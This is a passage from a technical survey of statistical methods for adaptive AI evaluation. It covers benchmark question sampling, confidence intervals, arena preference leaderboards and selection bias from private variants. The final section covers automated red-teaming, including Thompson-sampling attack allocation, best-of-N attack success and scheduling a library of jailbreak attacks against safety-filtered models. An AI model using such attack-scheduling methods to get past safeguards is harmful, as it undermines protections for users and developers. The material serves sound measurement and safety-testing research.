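The left side is the probability that the system has had K tests and the error is large, not the probability of a large error *given* that the system has had K tests. If a system ends up with exactly three tests in 1% of runs, a 5% bound on the joint event would hold even if the estimate were badly wrong in every one of those runs.

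In an adaptive evaluation K is random, so the evaluator has to sum the bound over every possible value of K, and also over all m systems if the interval is for the winner. Tolochinsky and colleagues do this in Theorem 2, which bounds the probability of picking the wrong system. An evaluator who wants intervals has to do the same, dividing the permitted 5% error probability among all the combinations. A system's estimate changes only when it is tested again, so intervals that cover every K remain valid whenever testing stops.

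The division widens the margin considerably. Suppose a system has had 1,000 tests on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, and passes half of them. Without predictions, the bound gives a margin of 4.5 points for one system and one K, and 11.4 points for 1,000 systems and every possible K. Predictions that halve the variance would reduce the larger margin to 8.5 points. Howard and colleagues' mixture bound, tuned for 1,000 tests, gives 7.7 points for 1,000 systems without using predictions.

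Another difficulty is that Theorem 1 takes the cap v as given, although the true variance depends on unseen scores. A cap of n²/4 always holds without predictions, but with them the only cap certain to hold is n², because the predictions might be exactly wrong. Using n² loses the benefit of good predictions. A practical interval would have to estimate the variance from the data and allow for the error in that estimate.

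The guarantee for picking the best system also gives no information at the exploration constant used in the experiments, a = 1. The guarantee bounds the probability of a wrong pick by a sum, and at a = 1 the K = 1 term is at least 1.7 for each system, however good the predictions are, so the bound is always above one.

### How well PULSE finds the best model

The evidence for PULSE therefore comes from experiments. Tolochinsky and colleagues replayed the results of about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks. They grouped the questions into two sets, MMLU-Pro and a mixture of about 9,500 questions from the other five benchmarks. They used the results of the older half of the models to calculate the questions' numbers, and the newer half, about 2,200 models, were the candidates. They also varied the difficulty by building contests among 1,000 models in which the top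 two were one, two or three points apart.

All methods ran questions in batches of 64 and could make up to 540,800 calls, about 2% of a full evaluation of 2,200 models on MMLU-Pro. Over 500 repetitions, PULSE found the best model more often than UCB-E at every budget. Its largest saving, the 46% reported earlier, was in reaching 95% accuracy. Part of this advantage comes from the older models' results, which UCB-E doesn't use.

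A third method used the same predictions without the correction term. It did worst on both sets of questions, for every gap and throughout the budget range, and was worse than using no predictions. This is probably because a strong model whose predicted scores are too low gets few tests, so real scores never replace enough of the predictions to correct its estimate.

These experiments measured how often each method identified the best model and how many calls that took, but not how often the intervals contained the true scores.

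### Choosing questions for a single system

PULSE chooses systems adaptively but draws each system's questions at random. An evaluator testing only one system may want to choose the questions adaptively, since there is little point in spending money on a question whose answer is almost certain.

Confidence sequences stay valid under any rule for choosing which system to test, but only if each question is drawn at random. Suppose a system correctly answers all 250 easy questions on a benchmark and 40% of the 250 hard ones, so its true score is 70%. If the evaluator picks a hard question 80% of the time because hard questions are more informative, the plain average tends toward 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%.

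Inverse propensity weighting corrects this if the evaluator knows q, each question's probability of being drawn. Here q is 0.2/250 = 0.0008 for an easy question and 0.8/250 = 0.0032 for a hard one. Each score is divided by 500q, so a right answer counts as 2.5 on an easy question and 0.625 on a hard one. The expected value is then 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.70, the correct value. Weighting would not work if the evaluator always took the question with the most uncertain prediction, for the same reason that it fails under UCB-E.

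Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine this weighting with predictions in a method called Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). PULSE later took over its data and the general form of its estimator. At each step, FAQ draws a question J from the whole benchmark with probability q_J and computes

φ = (average prediction over all N questions) + (S_J − Ŝ_J)/(N·q_J).

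The final estimate is the average of φ over a number of draws fixed in advance. It is unbiased for the same reason as PULSE's estimate. Its interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a large-sample approximation.

If the evaluator knew the probability p of a right answer to each question, the best selection probabilities would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A question with even odds would then come up about 2.3 times as often as one that the system has a 95% chance of getting right. But the predictions of p start out rough, so FAQ first favors questions that reveal the most about the new system and gradually shifts to the square-root rule. It also mixes in uniform sampling, 5% by default, which keeps 1/(N·q) from exceeding 20.

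Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on the 2,200 newer models, with budgets from 2.5% to 25% of the questions and 100 repetitions per model. When results for the older models were complete, FAQ needed only a fifth to a quarter as many questions as uniform sampling to produce intervals of the same width. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions gave intervals as narrow as uniform sampling gave with about 7,500. Measured coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets, and was stable across models of different accuracy and release date.

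The paper's uniform baseline is weaker than a simple average. The evaluator includes each question by a separate random draw and divides the number of right answers by the *planned* number of questions, which doubles the variance for a model that scores 50%. The comparison with the strongest of several other methods is more informative. Wu and colleagues picked that method after seeing the results, so as to favor the competition, and it would still need 1.8–2.4 times as many questions to match FAQ.

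The gain depends on the older results. When only 0.1% of them were available, FAQ had a small advantage at most budgets but none at the two largest. On a benchmark with no older results, where the predictions came from similar questions in MMLU-Pro, uniform sampling needed at most 1.32 times as many questions to match FAQ.

FAQ can draw the same question twice. To avoid repeats, Wu and colleagues tried giving used questions a probability of zero while keeping the original q in the formula. Coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets because the recorded probabilities no longer matched the real ones. If the used questions had held a quarter of the total probability, for example, every remaining question would be a third more likely to be drawn than its recorded q implies. PULSE samples without replacement safely by counting the known scores exactly and using the true probability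 of drawing each remaining question. However, it draws them uniformly, and Tolochinsky and colleagues leave combining this method with chosen questions to future work.

### Choosing questions and stopping early

FAQ's interval is valid when the number of questions is planned in advance, but not when the evaluation stops because the interval has become narrow enough. A finite-sample guarantee is also hard to get. Wu and colleagues calculate that with 1,200 questions and the 5% uniform share, a simple bound gives a margin of 157 percentage points, because a single answer can have a weight of 20.

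*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, ICML 2026) handles early stopping by building the interval from e-processes. It favors questions with uncertain outcomes and uses a surrogate, a cheaper source of predictions, for the questions it hasn't run. The combined signal is unbiased given the past, so a gambler can bet on it as on an ordinary score, and the interval is valid whenever the evaluator stops. CELEUS kept its coverage and reached the target precision with 54–62% fewer questions than the comparison methods.

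Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, are less optimistic about choosing questions. They also bet on FAQ's φ, and show why a small selection probability is costly in such a game. Since the gambler's wealth can't become negative, one rare question with a large weight limits the stake on every question. If h is the lowest selection probability, the largest stake on the proposition that the true score is above m is

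1/(m + 1/(Nh)).

For m = 0.5, the largest allowed stake is 0.67 under uniform sampling, where Nh = 1, and 0.049 when the floor on sampling probabilities is 5% of the uniform probability. If m is five points below the true score and φ has a variance of 0.1, the best stake would be about 0.5, ten times the limit with that floor. Choosing questions cleverly lowers the variance of φ, but the limit on the stake can prevent the gambler from exploiting the lower variance.

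They compared this game with a second one, which bets on how much better the current predictions explain each answer than any set of probabilities that average to m. The second game is the best possible if the predictions are right, and a low floor restricts it less than the first. But wrong predictions slow it directly, whereas in the first game they only add variance.

In simulations with 500 questions, no selection rule was consistently best. Uniform sampling was competitive for both games. In the first game, it did much better than a rule designed to make the gambler's wealth grow fastest, even when that rule knew every question's true probability. Hsu and Shekhar used synthetic data and describe the paper as a preliminary version.

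Others report clear gains from choosing questions. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that choosing questions with a surrogate model that takes little compute led to much more accurate evaluations than choosing them at random. The surrogate can be smaller than the tested model and needs no updating. However, an accurate estimate does not guarantee a valid confidence interval. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, train a policy to pick a subset of each benchmark. Wu and colleagues object that this approach assumes a probability model of which answers will be right.

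The difference between the two kinds of interval helps reconcile these results. Large weights matter less for FAQ's approximate interval, which depends on the observed variance, than for a betting interval, where each bet must allow for the worst possible draw. An evaluator with rich records of similar models and a fixed budget can expect a substantial saving from choosing questions. An evaluator who wants to be able to stop at any time, or whose new model is unlike the old ones, may do as well with random questions and a betting interval, which is also simpler to run.

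### Repeating the same task

All these methods use one recorded score per task. When a system's answers vary from run to run, the evaluator must divide the budget between new tasks and repeat runs of old ones. Cheng and colleagues study this division for M tasks with L planned runs each, where the goal is to estimate the average of all M × L results. Their main example is the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 880 tasks and five runs per task, or 4,400 results.

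If all five runs of each task would give the same result, one run per task gives the exact score. But the evaluator can't tell from those single runs whether the others would agree, so repeats are needed more for the confidence interval than for the estimate.

With a budget of 1,100 runs, the evaluator runs every task once and repeats 220 randomly chosen tasks, making all the choices before seeing any result. The estimate averages the runs within each task and then across tasks. The evaluator also counts the tasks whose two runs disagree and calculates an upper limit U on the expected number of disagreements. With t repeats, the variance of the estimate is at most

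(L − 1)·U / (2LMt),

and a standard inequality turns this into a margin. For LiveCodeBench, this interval, which they call Audit, has a margin of 1.0 point if none of the 220 pairs disagree, 2.1 points if ten do and 2.6 points if 20 do. A random sample of 1,100 of the 4,400 results has a margin of about 2.6 points at a score of 50%, so with Audit the repeats pay off if fewer than about one pair in 11 disagrees.

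Cheng and colleagues mostly used a second interval, Joint, which bounds the error in the score and the number of disagreements together. They replayed recorded results from 16 model configurations, 1,000 times each. With 1,100 runs, Joint was narrower on average than the interval from random sampling for 15 of the 16 configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%. It covered the target in at least 99% of replays at every budget, so it is still wider than necessary. Without repeats, the estimate's mean squared error was already 89% lower than under random sampling, but its interval was 56% wider.

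The advantage is specific to this setting. In the median configuration, all five runs agreed on 89% of the tasks. Joint gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions for agent tasks with up to two attempts per run, and in only 27 of 528 for runs of up to 1,000 responses. In both cases, the evaluator had to reserve enough budget to finish every run at its maximum length. On LiveCodeBench, skipping some tasks to allow more repeats also gave wider intervals than random sampling in all 16 configurations at each of the four budgets tried.

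An adaptive evaluator might hope to do better by deciding which task to repeat after seeing earlier results. Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on this. If every task must run at least once, then for any valid method there is some set of results, with all runs of each task in agreement, on which the average width is at least a constant times

1/√(M(t + 1)).

If the evaluator may skip tasks, t + 1 becomes t + √M. The proof compares a system whose runs always agree with one that has a few contrary results among its planned runs. The two systems look identical until the evaluator happens to find a contrary result, so earlier results don't help the evaluator choose where to look. Choosing the repeats in advance already achieves these rates, apart from the constant.

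The limit concerns the worst case among systems whose runs agree. Concentrating repeats on unstable tasks might still help for a system whose runs often disagree. But the guarantee for Audit assumes that the evaluator chose the repeats at random before seeing any outcome, and Cheng and colleagues note that coverage for repeats chosen later would need a separate proof.

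## Leaderboards built from adaptively paired votes

Voters on a preference leaderboard choose the better of two answers, whereas a benchmark grades each answer separately. A system's leaderboard results therefore depend on its opponents as well as its own quality, and an adaptive rule selects those opponents.

The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, whose operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Chatbot Arena*, a user types any prompt and gets answers from two systems. The site reveals the systems' names only after the user votes for one answer or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on some 50 systems.

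### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would favor systems that happened to meet weak opponents. The arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one ability number β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B))).

The predicted win probabilities depend only on differences between the βs, so adding the same amount to every β doesn't change them. The fitted βs make each system's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The arena multiplies them by 400/ln 10 ≈ 174 and adds a constant to get the published scores. On that scale, a system with a 100-point lead is predicted to win 64% of the time.

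The uncertainty is often large. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026 in which the top system's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29. Very few votes can also decide a close race for first place. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that deleting five well-chosen votes from a set of 57,477 arena votes changed which system ranked first.

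Since November 2025, the leaderboard has shown a "rank spread" for each system. Arena computes a system's best possible rank by counting the other systems whose lower bounds are above its upper bound, and its worst possible rank by counting those whose upper bounds are above its lower bound. If every interval contains its system's true value, every rank spread contains its system's true rank. This guarantees 95% coverage for the rank spreads only if the intervals have 95% simultaneous coverage, which separate 95% intervals don't provide.

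### Which pairs the arena shows

Chiang and colleagues' sampling rule favors the pair for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval the most. It shows each pair with a probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair has had and v is the estimated variance of its results. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as one with 400. The rule is adaptive because v depends on earlier votes, but n has much more influence, so in the long run the pairs get fairly similar numbers of votes.

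The operators later gave more weight to popularity. In a post for the site's second anniversary, LMArena said that it shows the best systems more often to keep users happy, and new systems more often to get a stable score quickly. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, calls the sampling of public systems "typically uniform", with adjustments of this kind. The adjustments can be large. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that on some days in early 2025, a single system from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of all votes, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

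### A ranking that depends on the pairs shown

If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, showing some pairs more often would affect only the precision of the scores. If the model is wrong, how often each pair is shown also affects the values the scores converge to. Collecting more votes doesn't remove this effect, which can occur even when the allocation rule isn't adaptive.

Suppose an arena has three systems and three equally large groups of users. The first group prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Each user's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which no three ability scores can reproduce. The table shows the fitted scores, centered on zero, with unlimited votes.

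| Share of votes on A–B, B–C and C–A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | +49 | −49 | 0 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | +49 | −49 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | −49 | 0 | +49 |

The fit is close to the actual win rate for the pair with the most votes and less accurate for the others. In the second row, it predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, close to the true 67%, but that C beats A only 43% of the time. Any of the three systems can come first, depending on which pair the arena shows most often.

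This can happen even when preferences aren't circular. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) considers six systems, a to f, where 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in the reverse order. Every system then beats every later one by 60% to 40%. If the arena paired only neighboring systems, the model would add the same score gap at each step and predict that a beats f 88% of the time.

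Dividing each vote's contribution to the fit by the propensity of its pair corrects this, as it does for benchmark scores. In the second row of the table, a vote on A–B then has a weight of 1.25 and every other vote a weight of 10, so each pair counts equally and the three systems tie. Chiang and colleagues fit their scores this way. They say they are estimating the Bradley–Terry scores that best describe votes spread evenly over all pairs, and they use "sandwich" standard errors, which are valid in large samples even if the model is wrong.

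Arena's policy states that scores "remain unbiased" under any sampling probabilities because votes are reweighted. This claim is too strong, since reweighting cannot correct for pairs that are never sampled, and the same policy excludes battles between two unreleased systems.

Reweighting also leaves the scores dependent on which systems are in the pool. If the arena retired C from the example, A would lead B by 120 points instead of tying with it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public systems had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena has since promised to mark retired systems explicitly.

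There is also a limit to what any single ranking can express. Haghtalab and colleagues give a second set of preferences with the same pairwise win rates as the first, so no reweighting of those rates can tell the two apart. Yet 40% of users in the first set like a, b and c least, while every user in the second has one of those three as a favorite. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different kind of ranking, which ensures that no large group of users would prefer some lower-ranked system to everything at the top.

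### PP-Rank: adding an AI judge to the votes

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge as well. Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, combines a judge's predictions with adaptively collected votes. It starts from the reweighted fit. For each system i, the scores have to satisfy

(1/T) · [sum over i's votes of (Y − p)/π] = 0.

Here T is the total number of votes, Y is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost, p is the Bradley–Terry prediction of that result, and π is the probability that the arena chose the pair, given the prompt and the history. Without π, this is the usual condition that predicted and actual wins match.

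The judge's prediction for a vote is F. The evaluator also has N further prompts that no person has rated, for which the judge can compare every pair of systems. PP-Rank changes the condition to

(1/N) · [sum over unrated prompts and i's opponents of λ(F − p)] + (1/T) · [sum over i's votes of ((Y − p) − λ(F − p))/π] = 0.

The first part treats the judge's outputs as votes, with weight λ. The second part uses the human votes to correct the judge's errors, and on average it exactly cancels the judge's contribution. PULSE uses real benchmark scores to correct its predictions in the same way.

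Suppose propensities are constant for a single pair of models, A and B, and the judge prefers A on 70% of the unrated prompts. On the prompts where people voted, the judge prefers A 66% of the time and people do so 58% of the time. The judge therefore overrates A by 8 points, and with λ = 1 the estimate of A's win rate is 70 − 8 = 62%. This is higher than the voters' 58% because the judge prefers A less often on the rated prompts than on the unrated ones, which suggests that the rated prompts were slightly unfavorable to A. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 60%, and with λ = 0 the judge has no influence and the estimate is 58%.

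PP-Rank chooses λ from the data to minimize the total variance of the scores, using a different value for each pair if necessary. In large samples, using the judge therefore cannot increase the total variance. In simulations, λ approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one. The evaluator then computes simultaneous intervals for all the differences between scores and declares A better than B if the interval for A's score minus B's lies above zero. Counting these declarations gives each system's possible ranks.

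### A policy that settles and keeps exploring

The intervals rely on a normal approximation, for which Sargent and colleagues require the sampling rule to meet two conditions. One is that the probability of showing each pair, given the prompt, converges to a fixed value. Otherwise the variance of the estimate depends on chance variation in early results, as it can for benchmark scores when systems tie.

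The other condition is an exploration floor, a minimum chance of being picked, for every pair. This is more demanding for votes than for benchmark scores because there are so many pairs. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so an arena that picks a pair at random 10% of the time guarantees each pair only a 0.22% chance of being picked for each vote, and a single vote can have a weight of 450. With 100 systems, the weights can reach 49,500.

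Letting the floor fall to zero for pairs that no longer seem interesting can limit how well their win rates can be estimated. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of showing a pair vanishes over time, and the votes on it are partly random, then no estimator of its win rate is regular at the √T rate. An estimator has that rate if its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. It is regular if the distribution of its errors doesn't change when the true win rate shifts by a tiny amount, which rules out estimators tuned to one particular value.

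For example, suppose the probability of showing the pair A–B at vote t is 1/√t. A–B then has about 200 votes after 10,000 in total, and about 2,000 after a million. With a hundred times as many total votes, the standard error is only about 3.2 times smaller, instead of ten times. The estimate still converges, but more slowly than intervals based on the √T rate require. This is compatible with the result of Hadad and colleagues, which allows propensities to shrink slowly, because their intervals can also narrow more slowly.

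A judge removes the problem only if it predicts every individual vote correctly. Predicting the average isn't enough, because people who see the same two answers often disagree. But a good judge allows a lower floor for the same precision. In a simulation with four systems, Sargent and colleagues lowered the floor until a bound on PP-Rank's variance matched the bound for reweighted votes alone, and let the sampling rule favor the cheapest systems. A judge given the true preference probabilities cut costs by 53%, a mediocre one by 14% and an uninformative one by 0.2%.

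### How much reweighting matters

The main experiment used about 64,000 prompts with answers from ten language models. Each run had 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge rated. Sargent and colleagues tried four sampling rules, each of which picked a pair at random 10% of the time.

The greedy rule otherwise showed pairs from the current top five. Uncertainty sampling favored pairs with similar scores. The 2024 arena rule came from Chiang and colleagues. The 2025 variant gave each system in the top 30% three times the weight of the others, so two top systems were paired nine times as often as two lower ones. The table gives the worst coverage of nominal 90% intervals across the 45 pairwise score differences.

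| Sampling rule | Votes only, unweighted | Votes only, reweighted | Judge and votes, unweighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Uncertainty | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena, 2024 | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Arena, 2025 variant | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

The figures of 87% and 88% are no cause for concern, because with 1,000 runs, measured coverage has a standard error of about one point, and the lowest of 45 measurements would often be about two points below 90% even if true coverage were exactly 90%. The unweighted intervals had adequate coverage under the 2024 arena rule because it spreads votes almost evenly, but their coverage was too low under the 2025 variant, which is much closer to the arena's current practice. Adding the judge without reweighting (a method called PPI++) made the shortfall worse.

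With the greedy rule, PP-Rank's intervals were 19% narrower than those from reweighted votes alone, and its squared error was 36% lower. It also recovered the exact order of the ten systems more often, but still in only 36% of runs, compared with 29% for reweighted votes alone.

A separate experiment with 200 runs tested how often the evaluator could certify the top system, meaning that the intervals put the best system first and ruled out the other nine. With evenly spread votes and reweighting, this happened in 38% of runs. An adaptive rule that concentrated votes on systems that could still be first raised the figure to 52%. PP-Rank with the same rule raised it to 74%, so more of the gain came from the judge than from adaptive sampling.

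The data set has no human comparisons, so Sargent and colleagues simulated them with a reward model, a program that scores answers, and recorded a tie when two scores were close. A panel of language models may well agree with a reward model more than with real users, so the judge could contribute less in practice. The reweighting results are more likely to carry over to human votes, since the bias comes from how pairs are chosen rather than from who votes.

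### SERPANT: pairwise verdicts at any time

PP-Rank's guarantee requires the number of votes to be fixed in advance, but an arena publishes its rankings continuously. Gu, Sun and colleagues designed SERPANT for this situation and presented it at ICML in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026). SERPANT runs an e-process for each ordered pair of systems and controls the probability of ever making a false declaration, under any stopping rule. It uses past votes to choose the next comparison with a tournament-like rule.

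SERPANT divides the permitted error equally among the ordered pairs, according to Khosravi and Huo, whose own rank sets apply only to systems that answer the same items. Ten systems form 90 ordered pairs, so at the 95% level a gambler's wealth has to reach 1,800. If one system wins 55% of the votes against another, even a gambler with the best possible stake needs about 1,500 votes on that pair. Spreading 10,000 votes evenly over the 45 pairs gives each only 222, which is typically enough for a verdict only if one system wins at least 63% of the time. Votes therefore need to be concentrated on the comparisons that matter.

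SERPANT doesn't need ability numbers, so a misspecified Bradley–Terry model can't distort its verdicts. In the circular example, it would eventually find from direct comparisons, correctly, that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But it also uses transitivity to extend its verdicts to pairs it hasn't settled directly, so after the first two verdicts it would falsely conclude that A beats C.

PP-Rank allows the choice of pair to depend on the prompt, because π accounts for it, whereas SERPANT assumes that prompts are independent draws from one distribution. If an arena sent mostly programming questions to A and B, the votes would measure which model is better at programming, and the bets would no longer be fair for the overall win rate.

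| | PP-Rank | SERPANT |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, with every pair counting equally | Which system in each pair users prefer |
| When the guarantee holds | At a planned number of votes, approximately, in large samples | At every look, in samples of any size |
| Sampling rule | Recorded probabilities that settle and stay above a floor | May depend on past votes, with no floor |
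| Preferences | May violate the Bradley–Terry model | Must be transitive if verdicts are extended to other pairs |
| What it certifies | Score differences, orderings, ranks and top-k membership | Orderings, ranks and top-k membership |

Neither method accounts for changes in users' tastes or in the systems during the evaluation. Sargent and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

### Private variants and published winners

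All these guarantees also assume that the leaderboard's operators know which systems were candidates for publication. Singh and colleagues argue that much of the selection on Chatbot Arena happened before anything became public. They found that companies could test many unreleased variants under false names and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 variants on the main arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the arena for images. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some of them work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

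When only the highest-scoring of several variants is published, its score tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the ordinary 95% interval for the highest score would contain the true value only about half the time. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know how many variants there were.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the best score rose by about 50 points with 20 variants according to the text, but by about 100 points with only ten according to the section's summary. Arena replied that the plot showed only the highest of several normal draws, with an arbitrary variance. Arena's own simulation, based on real arena data, gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*,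 Arena adds that the bias grows very slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as votes accumulate.

A rough calculation supports Arena on the part that is due to luck. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 27 independent errors averages about two standard errors, or 13 points. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, that average would be about 22 points.

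The larger figures probably include real differences between variants. Arena considers finding the best variant a legitimate use of the site, and a real improvement isn't an error in the published score. Singh and colleagues object partly because they think the practice is unfair, since a company that can try 27 variants may outrank one that has a better range of models but submits only one. Arena says that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024.

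Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real arena, submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, so the test shows ordinary sampling noise. But a company that publishes the higher of two scores exploits this noise, even if unintentionally. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

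Arena's main remedy is to collect fresh votes. If it tested a system before release, it now marks the system's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. How well this works depends on whether the score still includes the private votes from before release. If a system has 3,000 private votes and 2,000 fresh ones, and the score weights every vote equally, about 60% of the selection bias remains. A score based only on the fresh votes would have no selection bias, provided that the system hasn't changed.

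Singh and colleagues want the arena to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Even if the arena published only the number of variants, readers could correct the interval themselves. For the best of 27 variants, dividing the permitted error equally among all 27 would widen the published interval by about 59%.

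## Red-team budgets that follow the failures

Red teams try to make a system misbehave so that its developers learn how it fails. They move their budget to wherever failures have appeared, because attempts on parts of the system that have resisted everything so far are likely to be wasted. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the share of attempts that succeed then depends on how the team searches as well as on the system.

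*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red team that works this way. One language model writes a test, the target system responds, and another model judges whether the response is a failure. The default version has 12 risk categories. After an initial sweep through all of them, it chooses categories mainly by Thompson sampling, counting the target's failures as successes. If the target has passed one test in each category, every category has about an 8% chance of being tested next. If the target then fails the next test, that category's chance rises to about 19%.

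In a 99-round run, the first failure came in round 13, just after the initial 12-round sweep. The two most brittle categories got 58 of the remaining 87 rounds (67%), compared with about 15 under an even split. The other ten categories got about four tests each, including the sweep.

### What a red team can measure

A red-team result can refer to at least three quantities. The attack success rate for a stated mix of attacks is a weighted average,

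w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K,

where p is the share of attempts in a category that succeed and w is the weight the evaluator gives that category. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing such rates makes sense only under a stated threat model. The model has to specify what counts as a success, how attack goals are distributed, and what attackers can do, including how many attempts they get.

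An evaluator who worries about a well-informed attacker may care more about the highest p, the success rate of the strongest attack in a declared set, than about an average. The third quantity is whether the system has a particular failure at all. One confirmed example is enough to show that it does, so no confidence interval is needed. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red-teaming is done only for this purpose, not to measure a rate.

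### A success share that depends on the search

Suppose a system fails 2% of attempts in one category and 20% in another. With equal weights, its attack success rate is 11%. If an adaptive run puts 67% of its attempts in the weaker category, the pooled share of successes is about

0.67 × 20% + 0.33 × 2% ≈ 14%.

This share is neither the rate for the stated mix (11%) nor the rate for the strongest category of attack (20%). It also doesn't help show that a failure exists, because the first confirmed success already did. In a longer run, the share drifts toward 20% rather than 11%, because Thompson sampling gradually moves nearly all the attempts to the strongest category.

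Suppose a second system fails 11% of attempts in both categories. Under equal weights the two systems are equally safe, but the second looks safer because its expected share of failed attempts is 11% however the evaluator divides them. Results can also differ between two runs on the same system. If early luck leads the evaluator to put half the attempts in the weaker category in one run and 90% in the other, the failure rates will be about 11% and 18%.

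The comparison changes again for an attacker who can keep trying. If each request in a category has that category's failure rate and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 15 attempts per request succeeds at least once on 61% of requests to the first system and 83% of requests to the second. The first system looked worse in the adaptive run, but it holds up better against repeated attempts because it almost always resists on half of the requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal between two attack methods on a real model. One method succeeded more often with a single attempt, but the other had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

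Published comparisons sometimes mix these targets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses did, while the older one had only one response per request. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

CART's results show how much the search can affect the measured failure rate. Zhang and colleagues kept one target, Kimi K2.6, and tried all 49 combinations of seven models as test writer and judge. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, and the choice of test writer accounted for 74% of the variation among the runs. When they replayed a fixed set of prompts instead, the failure rate was between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge.

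Zhang and colleagues also report that with GPT-5.5 as the test writer, the average failure rate across the seven judges moved by only 0.1 points between 225 and 285 tests, which they take as evidence of stability. But the rates for individual judges had settled at values from 27.7% to 77.0%, and a cumulative rate can settle at a value specific to one search. They state that their rates describe what the search discovered, not how often failures occur in deployment, and that they give no confidence intervals.

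An unreliable judge can also make equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If a system fails once in a thousand attempts and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, the reported rate will be about 1.1%. Correcting for the allocation doesn't fix either problem.

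### Scheduling a fixed set of attacks

Some red teams choose from a fixed library of attacks instead of writing new ones. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to order 30 such attacks when the evaluator is limited to five attempts per harmful request. The evaluator moves on to the next request after the first success. One scheduler always uses the attacks in order of their past success rates, and another has a language model adjust that order for each request. A third uses Thompson sampling to learn from earlier requests, and a fourth combines all three sources of information.

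On GPT-5.2, the first attempt succeeded on 36% of requests with the fixed order and 44% with the combined scheduler. After five attempts, the rates were much closer, at 77% and 79.8%. A random order succeeded on only 5% of requests after one attempt and 19% after five. The system, library and budget were the same in every case.

Past success rates predicted attack success poorly once the evaluators added a safety filter to the system. The most successful attack in the earlier data dropped out of the top ten, and the fixed order succeeded on only 19% of requests within five attempts, while the combined scheduler reached 34.6%. An evaluator who used the fixed order would therefore have reported little more than half the vulnerability that the combined scheduler found with the same attacks. Under Thompson sampling, reordering the requests also changed the five-attempt success rate by 2 to 8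 percentage points, depending on the model and defense.

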